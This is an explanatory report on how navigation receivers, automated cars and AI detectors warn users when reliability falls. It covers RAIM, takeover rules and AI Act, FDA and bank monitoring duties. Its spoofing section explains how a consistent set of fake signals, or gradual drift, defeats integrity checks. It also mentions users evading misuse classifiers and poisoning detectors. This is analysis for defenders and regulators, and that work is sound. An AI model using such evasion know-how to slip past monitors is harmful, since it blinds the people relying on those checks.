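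1. **A fifth satellite permits a check.** Five distances fit a single position only if they agree, so a large misfit means that something is wrong. It doesn't show which satellite is at fault, because any four of the five still fit perfectly.
2. **A sixth permits exclusion.** The receiver leaves out each satellite in turn. If one is faulty, the other five should fit well only when the receiver leaves that one out.

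To measure the misfit, let y be the list of n measured distances, x the four unknowns and H a matrix describing where the satellites are in the sky. After a standard simplification, y = Hx plus errors. The receiver finds the best-fitting solution x̂ by least squares and computes the residuals, the parts of the measurements that the solution can't explain:

x̂ = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀy and r = y − Hx̂.

If each measurement has a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ, the sum of squared residuals divided by σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with n − 4 degrees of freedom. For one false alarm in 100,000 tests, the threshold is 19.5 with five satellites and 23.0 with six.

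The same arithmetic applies to a problem with one unknown. Suppose three instruments measure a plane's position along a line, each with a standard deviation of 5 metres, and read 100, 100 and 145. One reading is enough to give a position, so the second corresponds to the fifth satellite and the third to the sixth. The average is 115 and the residuals are −15, −15 and 30. The sum of their squares is 1,350, which divided by 25 gives 54, far above the threshold of 23.0. The other two readings agree exactly, so the receiver can exclude the 145. With only the readings 100 and 145, the test would still raise an alarm (40.5 against a threshold of 19.5), but it couldn't identify which reading was wrong.

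### Warning when a fault could go unnoticed

A smaller fault may not trigger the test, so the receiver also calculates a protection level, a distance that its error should almost never exceed without an alarm. One way to do this is solution separation, which compares the position calculated from all the measurements with the positions calculated by leaving out each one in turn. Joerger and Pervan's *Fault Detection and Exclusion Using Solution Separation and Chi-Squared ARAIM* analyses this method alongside the chi-squared test.

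Suppose the third instrument is faulty but the receiver has raised no alarm. With a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 for each comparison, the average of all three readings must then be within 9 metres of the average of the two good ones. The average of the two good readings has a standard deviation of 3.5 metres, so it is off by more than 19 metres only about once in ten million times. The position can therefore be wrong by at most about 28 metres. In general,

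protection level = the largest value, over all i, of (Tᵢ + K·σᵢ),

where Tᵢ is the alarm threshold for the comparison without measurement i, σᵢ is the standard deviation of the position without it, and K reflects the permitted risk. In the example, K is 5.33.

The receiver compares the protection level with the alert limit. If the protection level is 28 metres, the system can be used for an operation with a limit of 35 metres. With only two instruments, the level rises to 42 metres, and the receiver must warn the pilot even if both readings are perfect. The protection level depends on the number and arrangement of the measurements and on their expected errors, so an airline can estimate it before a flight.

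Excluding a faulty measurement can therefore leave too few measurements for the operation. In the example, the receiver removes the bad reading, but its protection level is then 42 metres, so the pilot must abandon the approach. Joerger and Pervan also show that exclusion reduces interruptions but raises integrity risk. One reason is that a receiver may exclude the wrong satellite and carry on.

Conventional RAIM supports only lateral guidance. An advanced version, ARAIM, combines several satellite systems and may support vertical guidance down to a height of about 60 metres, where misleading information would be more dangerous. The *ARAIM Milestone 2 Report* allows for higher fault rates in new satellite systems that decline as the systems mature, so the fault rates assumed in ARAIM's calculations have to be updated.

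All of this depends on knowing how large errors usually are. Inside GNSS's *What commitments have the various constellation providers made to GNSS users* describes commitments made through ICAO, in which each satellite operator states a standard deviation large enough for a normal distribution to bound the actual errors in its signals. If errors had the heavier tails of a Laplace distribution with the same standard deviation, about one in 1,900 would exceed 5.33 standard deviations, instead of one in ten million. *High-Availability Integrity Monitoring for Multi-Constellation GNSS Navigation with Non-Gaussian Errors* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2025) deals with heavy-tailed errors and with several simultaneous faults, which the simple version of RAIM doesn't cover.

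### False signals that agree with one another

Spoofing is the transmission of counterfeit satellite signals. A spoofer who fakes the signals of only one or two satellites will probably trigger RAIM, because the false distances conflict with the genuine ones. But a spoofer can also replace all the signals with a consistent set that gives a false position.

Let δ be the change in position and clock error that the spoofer wants. The spoofer changes the measurements from y to y + Hδ. Least squares then gives x̂ + δ, and the new residuals are

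(y + Hδ) − H(x̂ + δ) = y − Hx̂ = r.

The receiver's position has moved by δ, but the residuals have not changed. In the example with three instruments, readings of 145 from all three give residuals of zero and a protection level of 28 metres, although the position is 45 metres wrong. More satellites don't help if the spoofer fakes those too. The self-check only measures whether the signals agree, so it fails for the same reason as an anomaly detector facing mimicry.

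In June 2025, the International Air Transport Association and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency reported that losses of GPS signal had risen by 220% between 2021 and 2024. Jamming, which drowns out the genuine signals, also causes losses, and a successful spoofer may cause none, so the figure isn't a count of spoofing. The two organisations' plan called for better reporting of interference and for keeping a minimum network of ground-based navigation aids as a backup.

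Ground beacons help because a spoofer who imitates satellites doesn't automatically control them. An inertial navigation system, which tracks a plane's movements with gyroscopes and accelerometers, provides another independent check. But its error grows over time, so the check has to allow for some disagreement. If it allows a drift of one nautical mile an hour, a spoofer could stay within that limit and still shift the satellite position by about 300 metres in ten minutes. That is more than seven times the horizontal alert limit for a Category I approach. As with the gradual poisoning of a network detector's baseline, each step is small enough to look like ordinary error.

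### Asking a driver to take over

An automated lane-keeping system steers, accelerates and brakes on motorway-type roads without further commands from the driver, according to *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, from Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers these systems, has been in force since January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to it. The regulation originally limited the systems to 60 km/h. Amendments that took effect in January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and added rules on changing lanes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*.

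Manufacturers must state the conditions in which the system can drive, and the system must recognise when it is leaving them. It must also detect its own failures and respond to weather that shortens the range of its sensors, for instance by slowing down or refusing to switch on. The regulation, which the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) administers, then sets out what follows:

1. **The system asks the driver to take over.** Before a planned event, such as the end of the motorway, it must ask early enough for the car to stop in time if the driver doesn't respond. After an unexpected event or a failure, it must ask as soon as it detects the problem.
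2. **The request becomes more insistent.** This must happen within four seconds. Any built-in screen the driver is using for something else must switch that content off as soon as the request begins, as an earlier edition from UNECE explains.
3. **The car stops.** If the driver hasn't taken over, the system begins a minimal-risk manoeuvre. It normally has to wait at least ten seconds after the first request, but it may begin at once after a severe failure. The car turns on its hazard lights and slows down, usually braking at no more than 4 m/s².

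At a steady 130 km/h, a car travels 361 metres in ten seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop at that rate of braking, so the request would have to begin at least 524 metres before a planned event. At 60 km/h, 201 metres would be enough.

The system also monitors whether the driver can respond. It needs to detect at least two signs of this, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the past 30 seconds. If it doesn't, it gives a warning, then must ask the driver to take over within 15 seconds of the warning starting.

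Regulation No. 157 gives the driver ten seconds to react after the car asks them to take over, whereas ICAO's six-second time to alert begins when the navigation error passes its limit. The ten seconds therefore do not include the time the car takes to detect a problem. A lane-keeping system could take a minute to recognise fog and still issue its request immediately on detection. The regulation controls this detection delay through sensor requirements and pre-approval tests, which may not cover every kind of failure.

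### Whether ten seconds is enough

In a 2017 simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton, 26 drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control when asked to do so in the absence of an emergency. The slowest driver took far longer than the shortest period that Regulation No. 157 allows before the car starts to stop.

In a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues found that drivers respond faster when the situation is urgent, and faster to sounds or vibrations than to visual messages alone. Drivers using a handheld device responded more slowly. These results support the regulation's requirement for stronger warnings and its ban on distracting content on built-in screens, although a driver may still be holding a phone.

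Most such experiments measure how quickly drivers take the controls, not how well they understand the traffic. A driver who takes the wheel after three seconds ends the system's request but may still steer badly. Many of the experiments also took place in simulators, where participants expect to be tested and may respond faster than drivers who haven't had a takeover request for months.

A separate UN rule on driver assistance, available on EUR-Lex, warns that the better a system is, the more likely drivers are to trust it and the less they will supervise it over time. Drivers may therefore be less prepared for rare warnings, and frequent false alarms can teach them to ignore warnings. The minimal-risk manoeuvre limits the damage when the driver doesn't respond, but a car stopped in a motorway lane is itself a hazard.

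### The 2026 rules for automated driving systems

In June 2026, UNECE's vehicle standards forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The rules come in two parallel texts because countries belong to different international agreements.

One text, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and isn't in force yet. In a notice dated July 30, 2026, the United Nations (2026) calls it a draft and says it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months. A UN official expected it to take effect in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

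The other text is a Global Technical Regulation under a 1998 agreement to which the United States belongs. Each country is expected to start its own process for putting all or part of it into national law, and must explain if it decides it can't, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency.

The new rules set fewer fixed tests than Regulation No. 157. A Japanese official who helped lead the drafting said the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, a safety case, and monitoring and reporting in service than on pass/fail criteria. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough to sell. The official's explanation appears in session reports reproduced with UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

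The rules distinguish systems that need a person ready to take over from those that don't. If that person doesn't respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", normally a stop, according to *The UN GTR for ADS* by AUTOCRYPT, a vehicle security company. SAE, an engineering standards body, argues in *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) that both kinds of system must aim to stop in a safe place. A system that needs no driver therefore can't use a warning to the occupants as its fallback.

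Manufacturers must also report certain events to the authorities, including a vehicle's failure to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needed to. But SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal for the guidance on these reports, notes that the text doesn't require a report if the vehicle stops in an unsafe place or comes into conflict with other road users while stopping. Cars could therefore stop in dangerous places increasingly often without an authority receiving any reports of failed stops. The authority might learn of this only after a collision or through another reporting category.

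The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US industry group, objected to some of the reporting thresholds in an earlier draft of the Global Technical Regulation. It argued that counting any injury that needs "medical attention" could include someone who gets a bandage at a pharmacy, and that a car could need towing because a minor collision damaged a sensor. Manufacturers have an interest in reporting less, but the second objection is reasonable, because a count of towed cars partly measures how fragile the sensors are.

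However, a low threshold makes a decline visible sooner. Suppose a fleet normally has four reportable events a month and the true rate doubles. Eight or more events in a month would occur by chance about 5% of the time, so one such month is weak evidence of a decline. After three months, the fleet would have about 24 events instead of 12, and chance alone would produce that many only about 0.15% of the time. If a higher threshold removed nine tenths of the events, gathering the same evidence would take 30 months. The authority also needs to know how far the fleet drove, because a fleet that doubles in size will report about twice as many events even if it is just as safe.

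The group's other main complaint is that the draft requires driving "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver" without defining a baseline or a way to measure performance against it. ICAO's alert limits are clear on both points, but they apply to position, which has a single correct value, unlike good driving.

### What carries over to detection models

Operators of detection models could, as in aviation, decide three things separately: how much error is tolerable, how long excessive error may continue without a warning, and how often a warning may fail. They could set a minimum detection rate in place of an alert limit. However, a detection rate is harder to measure than a position error. Aviation has ground stations at surveyed positions, where engineers can compare a satellite position with the true one at any moment. Operators of detectors usually need labelled examples,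 although they can create some themselves, as developers of AI-text detectors can by producing text with a new generator when it comes out.

The idea behind a protection level also applies to detection models: a warning is required when the evidence is too weak to rule out a dangerous error. Suppose a malware detector must catch at least 80% of malicious files. If it catches 270 of 300 known malicious files, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 86% to 93%, which is good evidence that it meets the requirement. If it catches 9 of 10, the measured rate is still 90%, but the interval runs from about 56% to nearly 100%. The operator would then have to warn users that the detector's reliability is unconfirmed, even without proof that it had failed. This works only if the known files resemble the malware the detector currently faces.

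Redundancy is harder to reproduce with detectors. Satellites provide separate measurements of the same position, and a fault in one seldom affects the rest. Several detectors can check the same file, but those trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes. If three detectors each miss 10% of attacks independently, all three miss only one attack in 1,000. If half of each detector's misses are attacks that evade all three, and the rest are independent, all three miss about 50 in 1,000. The detectors agree on those 50 attacks, so a test based on disagreement would not find them.

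Detectors also lack the kind of physical model that justifies aviation's small probabilities. Engineers know how satellites move and how signals travel, and operators commit to bounds on the remaining errors. No comparable theory predicts what malware authors will write next year or how often a new jailbreak will appear, so a provider that promised no more than two unwarned failures in ten million would have no basis for calculating that figure. Even in aviation, the calculation no longer holds once a spoofer controls all the signals.

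Regulation No. 157 also requires a plan for what happens if nobody responds to the warning, a requirement many detectors could meet. The right fallback depends on what the detector protects. A hospital that switches off a sepsis alarm can rely on its doctors and nurses, as Michigan's did in 2020. An antivirus service that switches off its detector lets every malicious file through, so it would need another safeguard, such as holding new files until an older detector or an analyst has checked them.

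## What European and American rules require after deployment

The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires logs, monitoring after release and reports of serious incidents for systems it classes as high-risk. But unlike aviation rules for navigation receivers, it doesn't require a system to warn its user when it becomes less reliable. The main American rules for medical devices, federal agencies and banks don't either. They leave it to people to notice a decline, and usually to decide how large it must be before they tell anyone.

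The Act divides duties between providers, who develop a system and put it on the market, and deployers, who use it. For a sepsis model, the software company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

### What the system must do

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify situations in which the system may pose a risk, and must support later monitoring. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. That minimum would be too short for a credit-scoring model, because lenders wait one to three years to learn whether borrowers repay. Logs also only preserve evidence, so a sepsis model that recorded every score in spring 2020 would have complied with Article 12 without alerting anyone that the patients had changed.

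Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance over the system's lifetime. It also deals with two ways in which detectors go wrong:

- **Feedback loops.** If a system keeps learning after release, its developers must reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence its future inputs. This would probably cover a hospital model that continually retrains on records its own alerts have altered. It is less clear that it covers a company that builds a separate model from those records.
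- **Attacks.** Where appropriate, developers must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes.

Developers can make a system more robust with backup or fail-safe plans. Recital 75 gives the example of a mechanism that safely stops a system when it operates outside set boundaries, which resembles abstention. But recitals explain a law and aren't binding, and Article 15 leaves the choice of method to the provider. The duty to detect attacks doesn't include telling the user about them.

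### What users and overseers must be able to know

Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions that state the system's accuracy, how the provider measured it, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change it. The instructions must also cover the system's expected lifetime and maintenance. They describe what the provider knew when it wrote them, as did the list of limits OpenAI published with its text detector in 2023. Since the Act requires the information to be correct, a provider that learns its accuracy figure is out of date arguably has to update it. But Article 13 sets no deadline for the update and doesn't require the provider to contact people who read the old version.

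Article 14 comes closest to requiring a reliability signal. The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can monitor its operation and detect anomalies and unexpected performance, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. They must also be able to stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on its output. Someone who sees only a detector's alerts, like the analysts in the million-file example, can't do this well.

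Recital 73 suggests that systems should include mechanisms to inform overseers when and how to intervene. A regulator could argue that Article 14 requires a warning whenever overseers have no other way to notice a decline in reliability. But a provider could reply that training, a dashboard or periodic tests also meet the requirement, and the text supports that reading too.

### What deployers and providers must report

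Article 26 requires deployers to monitor a system according to its instructions and pass relevant information to the provider. If they have reason to think it may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, they must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. They must report a serious incident immediately. If a hospital facing the same situation as Michigan's in 2020 judged that the high volume of alerts put patients at risk, it could comply by pausing the alerts and notifying the provider and the authorities.

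Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime and to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. The data may come from deployers or other sources. If a provider has reason to think that a system no longer complies, Article 20 requires it to correct, disable, withdraw or recall the system immediately and to inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If the system also presents a risk, the provider must tell the authorities.

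Together, these articles can lead a provider to warn deployers that its system has become less reliable. This can happen if monitoring shows that accuracy has fallen below the level the provider declared, and the provider concludes that the system no longer performs consistently. It is difficult to decide when the evidence is strong enough. Suppose a provider declares a detection rate of 90%, then tests the system on 30 known cases in a month and it catches 24, or 80%. If the true rate were still 90%, a result at least this poor would occur by chance about 7% of the time. For three such months combined, the probability would be about 0.3%. The Act doesn't specify when the provider has reason to consider the system non-compliant, or whether 80% might still be an appropriate level.

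Article 73, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to report a serious incident as soon as they establish that the system probably caused it, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents also include serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

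Incident reports are a poor way to detect gradual decline. If a sepsis model's detection rate falls from 60% to 45%, a hospital with 100 cases a month will have 55 misses instead of 40. The 15 additional misses look no different from the 40 expected ones, and staff may recognise sepsis in many of these patients without an alert.

For medical devices, Article 73 requires reports only of fundamental-rights breaches, because EU device law already covers harm to health. That law comes closer to requiring manufacturers to report drift. The Medical Device Regulation counts a deterioration in a device's performance as an incident, and its Article 88 requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant increase in the rate of non-serious incidents if it could significantly affect the balance of benefits and risks. Manufacturers set the expected rate themselves, but must do so in advance.

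### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The EU has postponed most of the AI Act's high-risk duties. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on July 27, 2026, sets new dates for the rules on classification, system requirements, and the obligations of providers and deployers:

- December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment
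- August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already come under certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

The Omnibus delays Articles 12 to 15, 20 and 26 by 16 months for the listed uses and by a year for products, but does not change their wording.

Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, which the Omnibus did not postpone, so *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, from the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert, lists them as applying to AI in regulated products since August 2, 2026. It is hard to see what they can require of providers yet. The rules that determine which products are high-risk, and the requirements that Article 72 tells providers to check those products against, don't apply until 2028.

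Many existing systems may never come under these duties. If a high-risk system reaches the market before the relevant date, the Act applies only if its design later changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling units of the same design. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not the design changes. The exemption for unchanged designs covers the systems most exposed to drift, those that stay the same while their inputs change. It could also discourage updates if providers fear that retraining counts as a significant change. Neither the amended article nor the recital that explains it mentions retraining.

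The Omnibus also loosened the rules for monitoring plans. In *Chapter IX* of the original Act, Article 72 required the European Commission, the EU's executive, to adopt a binding template by February 2, 2026, with a list of what each plan had to include. The current text, reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, requires the Commission to issue guidance with a template by September 2, 2027. A recital to the Omnibus calls this template voluntary and says providers should have more freedom to fit monitoring to their organisation. The new deadline falls only three months before the main duties begin for providers of systems listed in Annex III.

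Another change applies when a company modifies someone else's system so substantially that it becomes the new provider. The original provider must then tell the new one about known limitations and failure modes, unless it has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The duty arises at the handover and doesn't explicitly require the original provider to warn about failures discovered later.

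The requirements for medical devices could still change. By August 2, 2027, the Commission must specify where product-safety laws already provide equivalent protection. It can then limit several of the AI Act's requirements for those products, including those in Articles 12 to 15 and 20.

### Detectors outside the high-risk class

The AI Act's high-risk duties don't reach most of the detectors that face deliberate evasion:

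- **Financial fraud.** Annex III covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness, with an exception for those that detect financial fraud.
- **Malware and network attacks.** Annex III covers safety components of critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supply. Recital 55 says that components used solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components.
- **Military and national security.** Article 2(3) excludes systems used exclusively for these purposes from the whole Act.
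- **AI-generated text and misuse of language models.** Annex III doesn't list detectors for either. It does list systems that detect cheating during tests at schools and universities, which could include a text detector used in an exam.

The exception for cybersecurity has a weaker legal basis than the others because it appears only in a recital. The Act's definition of a safety component includes any component whose failure endangers health, safety or property, and the Omnibus adds a paragraph to Article 6 confirming that AI qualifies as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. A regulator could argue that this includes an intrusion detector at a water plant, although the recital suggests that the legislators intended otherwise.

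As a result, Article 15's protections against poisoning and evasion don't apply to many of the systems that need them most. One argument for excluding fraud and malware detectors is that they need frequent updates, which formal compliance work could delay. Banks also bear many of the losses from fraud, which gives them a reason to keep their detectors accurate. That incentive is weaker for antivirus companies, because their customers suffer most of the damage when a detector misses malware.

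The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers antivirus software. It requires manufacturers to notify the authorities within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product. It is doubtful whether a lower detection rate for new malware counts as such a vulnerability.

Automated driving and aviation have their own laws, and only a few articles of the AI Act apply to them directly. The Omnibus moved machinery into this group, but it also requires the Commission to add rules to machinery law that reflect Articles 72 and 73. Those rules must apply by August 2, 2028.

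The Omnibus could require providers of image generators to keep their misuse classifiers effective. From December 2, 2026, it bans systems that can foreseeably and reproducibly generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless the provider has reasonable and adequate safeguards. Providers must also correct misuse that they observe or others report. A recital lists content classification and abuse detection among the possible safeguards, and mentions corrective action when people get around them. A provider whose classifier stops working because users have learned to evade it would therefore have to fix the problem, but the ban doesn't require it to announce the failure.

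### Medical devices in the United States

In the United States, a significant change to a medical device usually requires a new application to the FDA, which makes it slower to repair a model that has drifted. Under a 2022 law, a manufacturer can instead ask the FDA to approve changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. FDA guidance finalised in December 2024 describes the plan's three parts: the planned modifications, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application if it follows the protocol.

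For example, a manufacturer might plan to retrain a sepsis detector every year and release the new version only if it catches at least 80% of cases. This threshold doesn't apply to the version already in use. If that version now catches only 50% of cases, the plan lets the manufacturer fix it faster, but someone still has to discover the problem. A manufacturer can include monitoring in its plan, but submitting a plan is voluntary.

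The binding duty to report comes from older rules that apply to all devices. Manufacturers must notify the FDA within 30 days of learning that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or that it malfunctioned in a way that would probably cause one if it happened again. They have five working days if they need to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. Under the rules, a malfunction is a failure to meet performance specifications, which include claims on the label, or to otherwise perform as intended. A detector that catches 50% of cases when it is labeled as catching 80% has therefore arguably malfunctioned. But the manufacturer must first learn of the lower rate, and if the label is vague, the FDA has little to compare that rate with.

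In recent years, the FDA has paid more attention to how AI devices perform in use. *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, an article by the law firm Fenwick, describes how the agency moved from an early idea for a special approval route for adaptive algorithms to detailed recommendations for a device's whole life, including continuous monitoring.

The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) acknowledged that tests on past data and static benchmarks aren't designed to predict how a device will behave as conditions change. It asked hospitals, manufacturers and others which measures they use, how they combine automated monitoring with expert review, what triggers a closer evaluation, and how they define and respond to a decline. The comment period closed on December 1, 2025. The request imposed no new duty, since the FDA said it was not draft or final guidance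 and did not propose any policy change.

The request also uses "data drift", "concept drift" and "model drift" interchangeably. Any later rule would have to avoid this, because a monitor that tracks only inputs might satisfy a rule written in those terms and still miss pure concept drift.

### Federal agencies and banks

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees US federal agencies for the White House, set rules for their use of AI in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. OMB presumes that this category includes systems that detect weapons, violent activity or fraudulent use of government services, and systems used for medical diagnosis or the safety functions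 of critical infrastructure. The memorandum therefore covers some fraud detectors, but only when federal agencies use them. It doesn't cover national security systems.

Agencies had until April 2026 to put minimum practices in place for high-impact AI. These include testing before use, periodic human review, and monitoring designed to detect unforeseen circumstances and changes in the system, its data or its context. The changes listed in the monitoring requirement describe drift well. An agency must also have a plan to stop using a system that isn't performing at an appropriate level. Where practicable, the system needs a fail-safe to reduce the risk of significant harm.

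The memorandum doesn't define an appropriate level or require an agency to tell OMB when performance falls. An agency must, however, report to OMB within 30 days of granting or revoking a waiver from the minimum practices, and publish a summary of each waiver. OMB would therefore learn if an agency stopped monitoring a detector under a waiver, but might not learn if an agency's monitoring found a serious decline. Small pilot programmes are exempt if they meet certain conditions.

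US guidance on banks' models is not binding. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other supervisors, replaced guidance from 2011 and a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering. It recommends that banks check whether their models still perform as expected when products, clients, data or markets change. If errors keep exceeding a bank's own thresholds, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. The same principles apply to models that banks buy, even when the seller withholds the code or training data.

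The 2011 guidance recommended reviewing each model at least once a year. The new version lets the timing depend on the model and its use, and says it will be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It states that supervisors won't criticise a bank for failing to follow it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to a breach of the law or an unsafe practice.

The guidance covers conventional fraud detectors but excludes generative AI and agentic AI, which can carry out tasks with some independence. If a bank replaced its fraud model with a language model, the guidance would no longer cover the detector, although the agencies say the bank's own risk management should still decide what controls to apply. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, says the agencies planned to ask for information about banks'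 use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

### Flexible duties or unenforceable ones

Legislators and supervisors defend flexible duties by arguing that no single monitoring method suits everyone. The Federal Reserve says in its guidance that a practice that works for one bank may be ineffective at another with different risks. The evidence on detectors supports this. Hospitals needed very different alarm thresholds for the same sepsis model. A legal limit on the population stability index would have required a report about the harmless new compiler but not about the failing malware detector. A fixed public limit could also help attackers, who would know how much they could change without triggering a report.

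Monitoring methods are also immature. In *Monitoring AI Systems In Production*, the lawyer Gauci (2026) cites a report by the US standards agency NIST that found no validated methods or agreed metrics for monitoring AI in use. On that evidence, a detailed rule could lock in a poor test. But Gauci points out that the AI Act already makes monitoring mandatory, so companies have to comply without knowing what regulators will accept. He calls for common standards and clearer guidance.

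Vague duties are also hard to enforce. A provider can write a plan, collect data and conclude that a fall in its detection rate from 90% to 80% is acceptable. To show a breach, a regulator would have to prove that 80% is inappropriate for that system or that the provider should have investigated sooner. The rules can also discourage careful measurement, because a provider that measures carefully is more likely to find problems it must correct and disclose. Article 72 reduces this effect by requiring active data collection, but it doesn't specify how often to measure a detection rate or how precise the estimate must be.

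For many of the Act's obligations, a company that fails to comply can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Omnibus lets the EU's AI Office impose fines under the same provision for breaches of any applicable article involving the systems it supervises, which include many built by the developer of the underlying general-purpose model. Although these fines are large, they don't make a breach easier to prove.

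The need for flexibility is a convincing reason not to set one numerical limit for all detectors, but a much weaker reason not to make each provider state its own limit before release. Article 15 already requires providers to declare an accuracy level, and EU device law requires them to specify an expected rate of incidents. Neither requires the same number for every product.

The table compares the duties. None has a deadline that starts when the system becomes unreliable, as aviation's six-second limit does.

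| Rule | Who must monitor | What triggers a report | To whom | How soon | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 72 and 20 | Provider | Reason to consider that the system no longer complies | Distributors and deployers, plus authorities if it presents a risk | Immediate correction, with no number of days for the notice | No common one, but the provider declares an accuracy level |
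| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer | Reason to think the system presents a risk, or a serious incident | Provider and authorities | Without undue delay for a risk, immediately for an incident | None for accuracy |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider | A serious incident with a probable link to the system | Authorities where it happened | Within 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for the widest or most disruptive incidents | Type of harm |
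| US medical device reporting | Manufacturer | A death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction | FDA | 30 days, or 5 working days in urgent cases | Type of harm, with label claims helping to define a malfunction |
| M-25-21 | Federal agency | A waiver, but not a decline in performance | OMB | 30 days | "Appropriate level", undefined |
| US bank guidance | Bank, as a recommendation | None | Nobody outside the bank | No deadline | The bank's own |

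## What a duty to report reduced reliability would have to specify

Most rules that apply after deployment require someone to monitor a system but don't specify how far its reliability must fall before users hear of it. To create a duty to warn, legislators would have to decide which quantity providers report, what baseline they compare it with, how large a fall requires a warning, how soon the warning must come, how many false alarms are acceptable, who receives the warning and what happens next. All of these choices depend on how many labels someone will pay for.

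### What practitioners consider unsettled

In April and May 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, held three workshops on monitoring AI systems in use. Attendees included 33 federal staff, 26 outside experts and, at the largest workshop, 157 people from companies, universities and testing organisations. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) sorted the attendees' comments and excerpts from 87 papers by theme.

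Attendees said they lacked good sets of correct answers to check a system's outputs against. They asked whether anyone had established performance baselines and wanted thresholds that would trigger a review. They didn't know how to tell when a model had become stale, or what to do after detecting an anomaly. One asked how anyone could trust companies to monitor their own compliance when compliance failures are so common.

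These comments are anonymous and come from notes, and the attendees weren't a representative sample. The comments are good evidence that the problems exist, but not of how common each one is. Rao and colleagues also focus on generative AI, although they consider the ideas relevant to other machine learning. They don't propose a rule. In *New Report*, a March 2026 summary, NIST asks for comments on how it could best help.

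### Auditing the files that nobody looks at

The missing labels matter most for the inputs a detector lets through. In the million-file example, analysts could have found the malware detector's failure by labelling a random sample of the files it hadn't flagged. On a normal day, 1,000 of the 981,100 unflagged files are malicious, so a sample of 3,000 should contain about three malicious files. When the detection rate drops to 60%, 4,000 of 984,100 are malicious, and the sample should contain about 12.

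The actual number varies by chance and closely follows a Poisson distribution. If λ is the expected number of misses in the sample, the probability of finding exactly k is

P(k) = e^(−λ) · λᵏ / k!

Suppose the provider raises an alarm when an audit finds nine or more misses. Adding up the probabilities for nine and above gives 0.4% on a normal day, which is the chance of a false alarm, and 86% on the bad day, which is the chance of catching the failure. Other alarm levels trade one kind of error for the other:

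| Misses that trigger an alarm | False alarm, per audit | At least one false alarm in 52 weekly audits | Catches a fall to 60% | Catches a fall to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3.7% | 86% | 96% | 41% |
| 9 | 0.4% | 20% | 86% | 16% |
| 12 | 0.01% | 0.4% | 56% | 2% |

Only labeling more files reduces both false alarms and missed declines. With 6,000 labeled files and an alarm at 14 misses, the false-alarm rate is still 0.4%, but the audit catches a fall in the detection rate to 60% in 99% of cases and a fall to 80% in 34%.

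The time and money an audit takes depend on what analysts have to label. Both *TESSERACT* papers give an estimate that an average company can label 80 files a day, so 3,000 files would take more than five weeks. In that time, the failing detector would let through an extra 112,500 malicious files. An antivirus service of this size presumably has more analysts. Cloudera Fast Forward Labs quotes a 2017 estimate that works out at two cents a label for hate speech on Twitter, so an audit of 3,000 tweets would cost $60.

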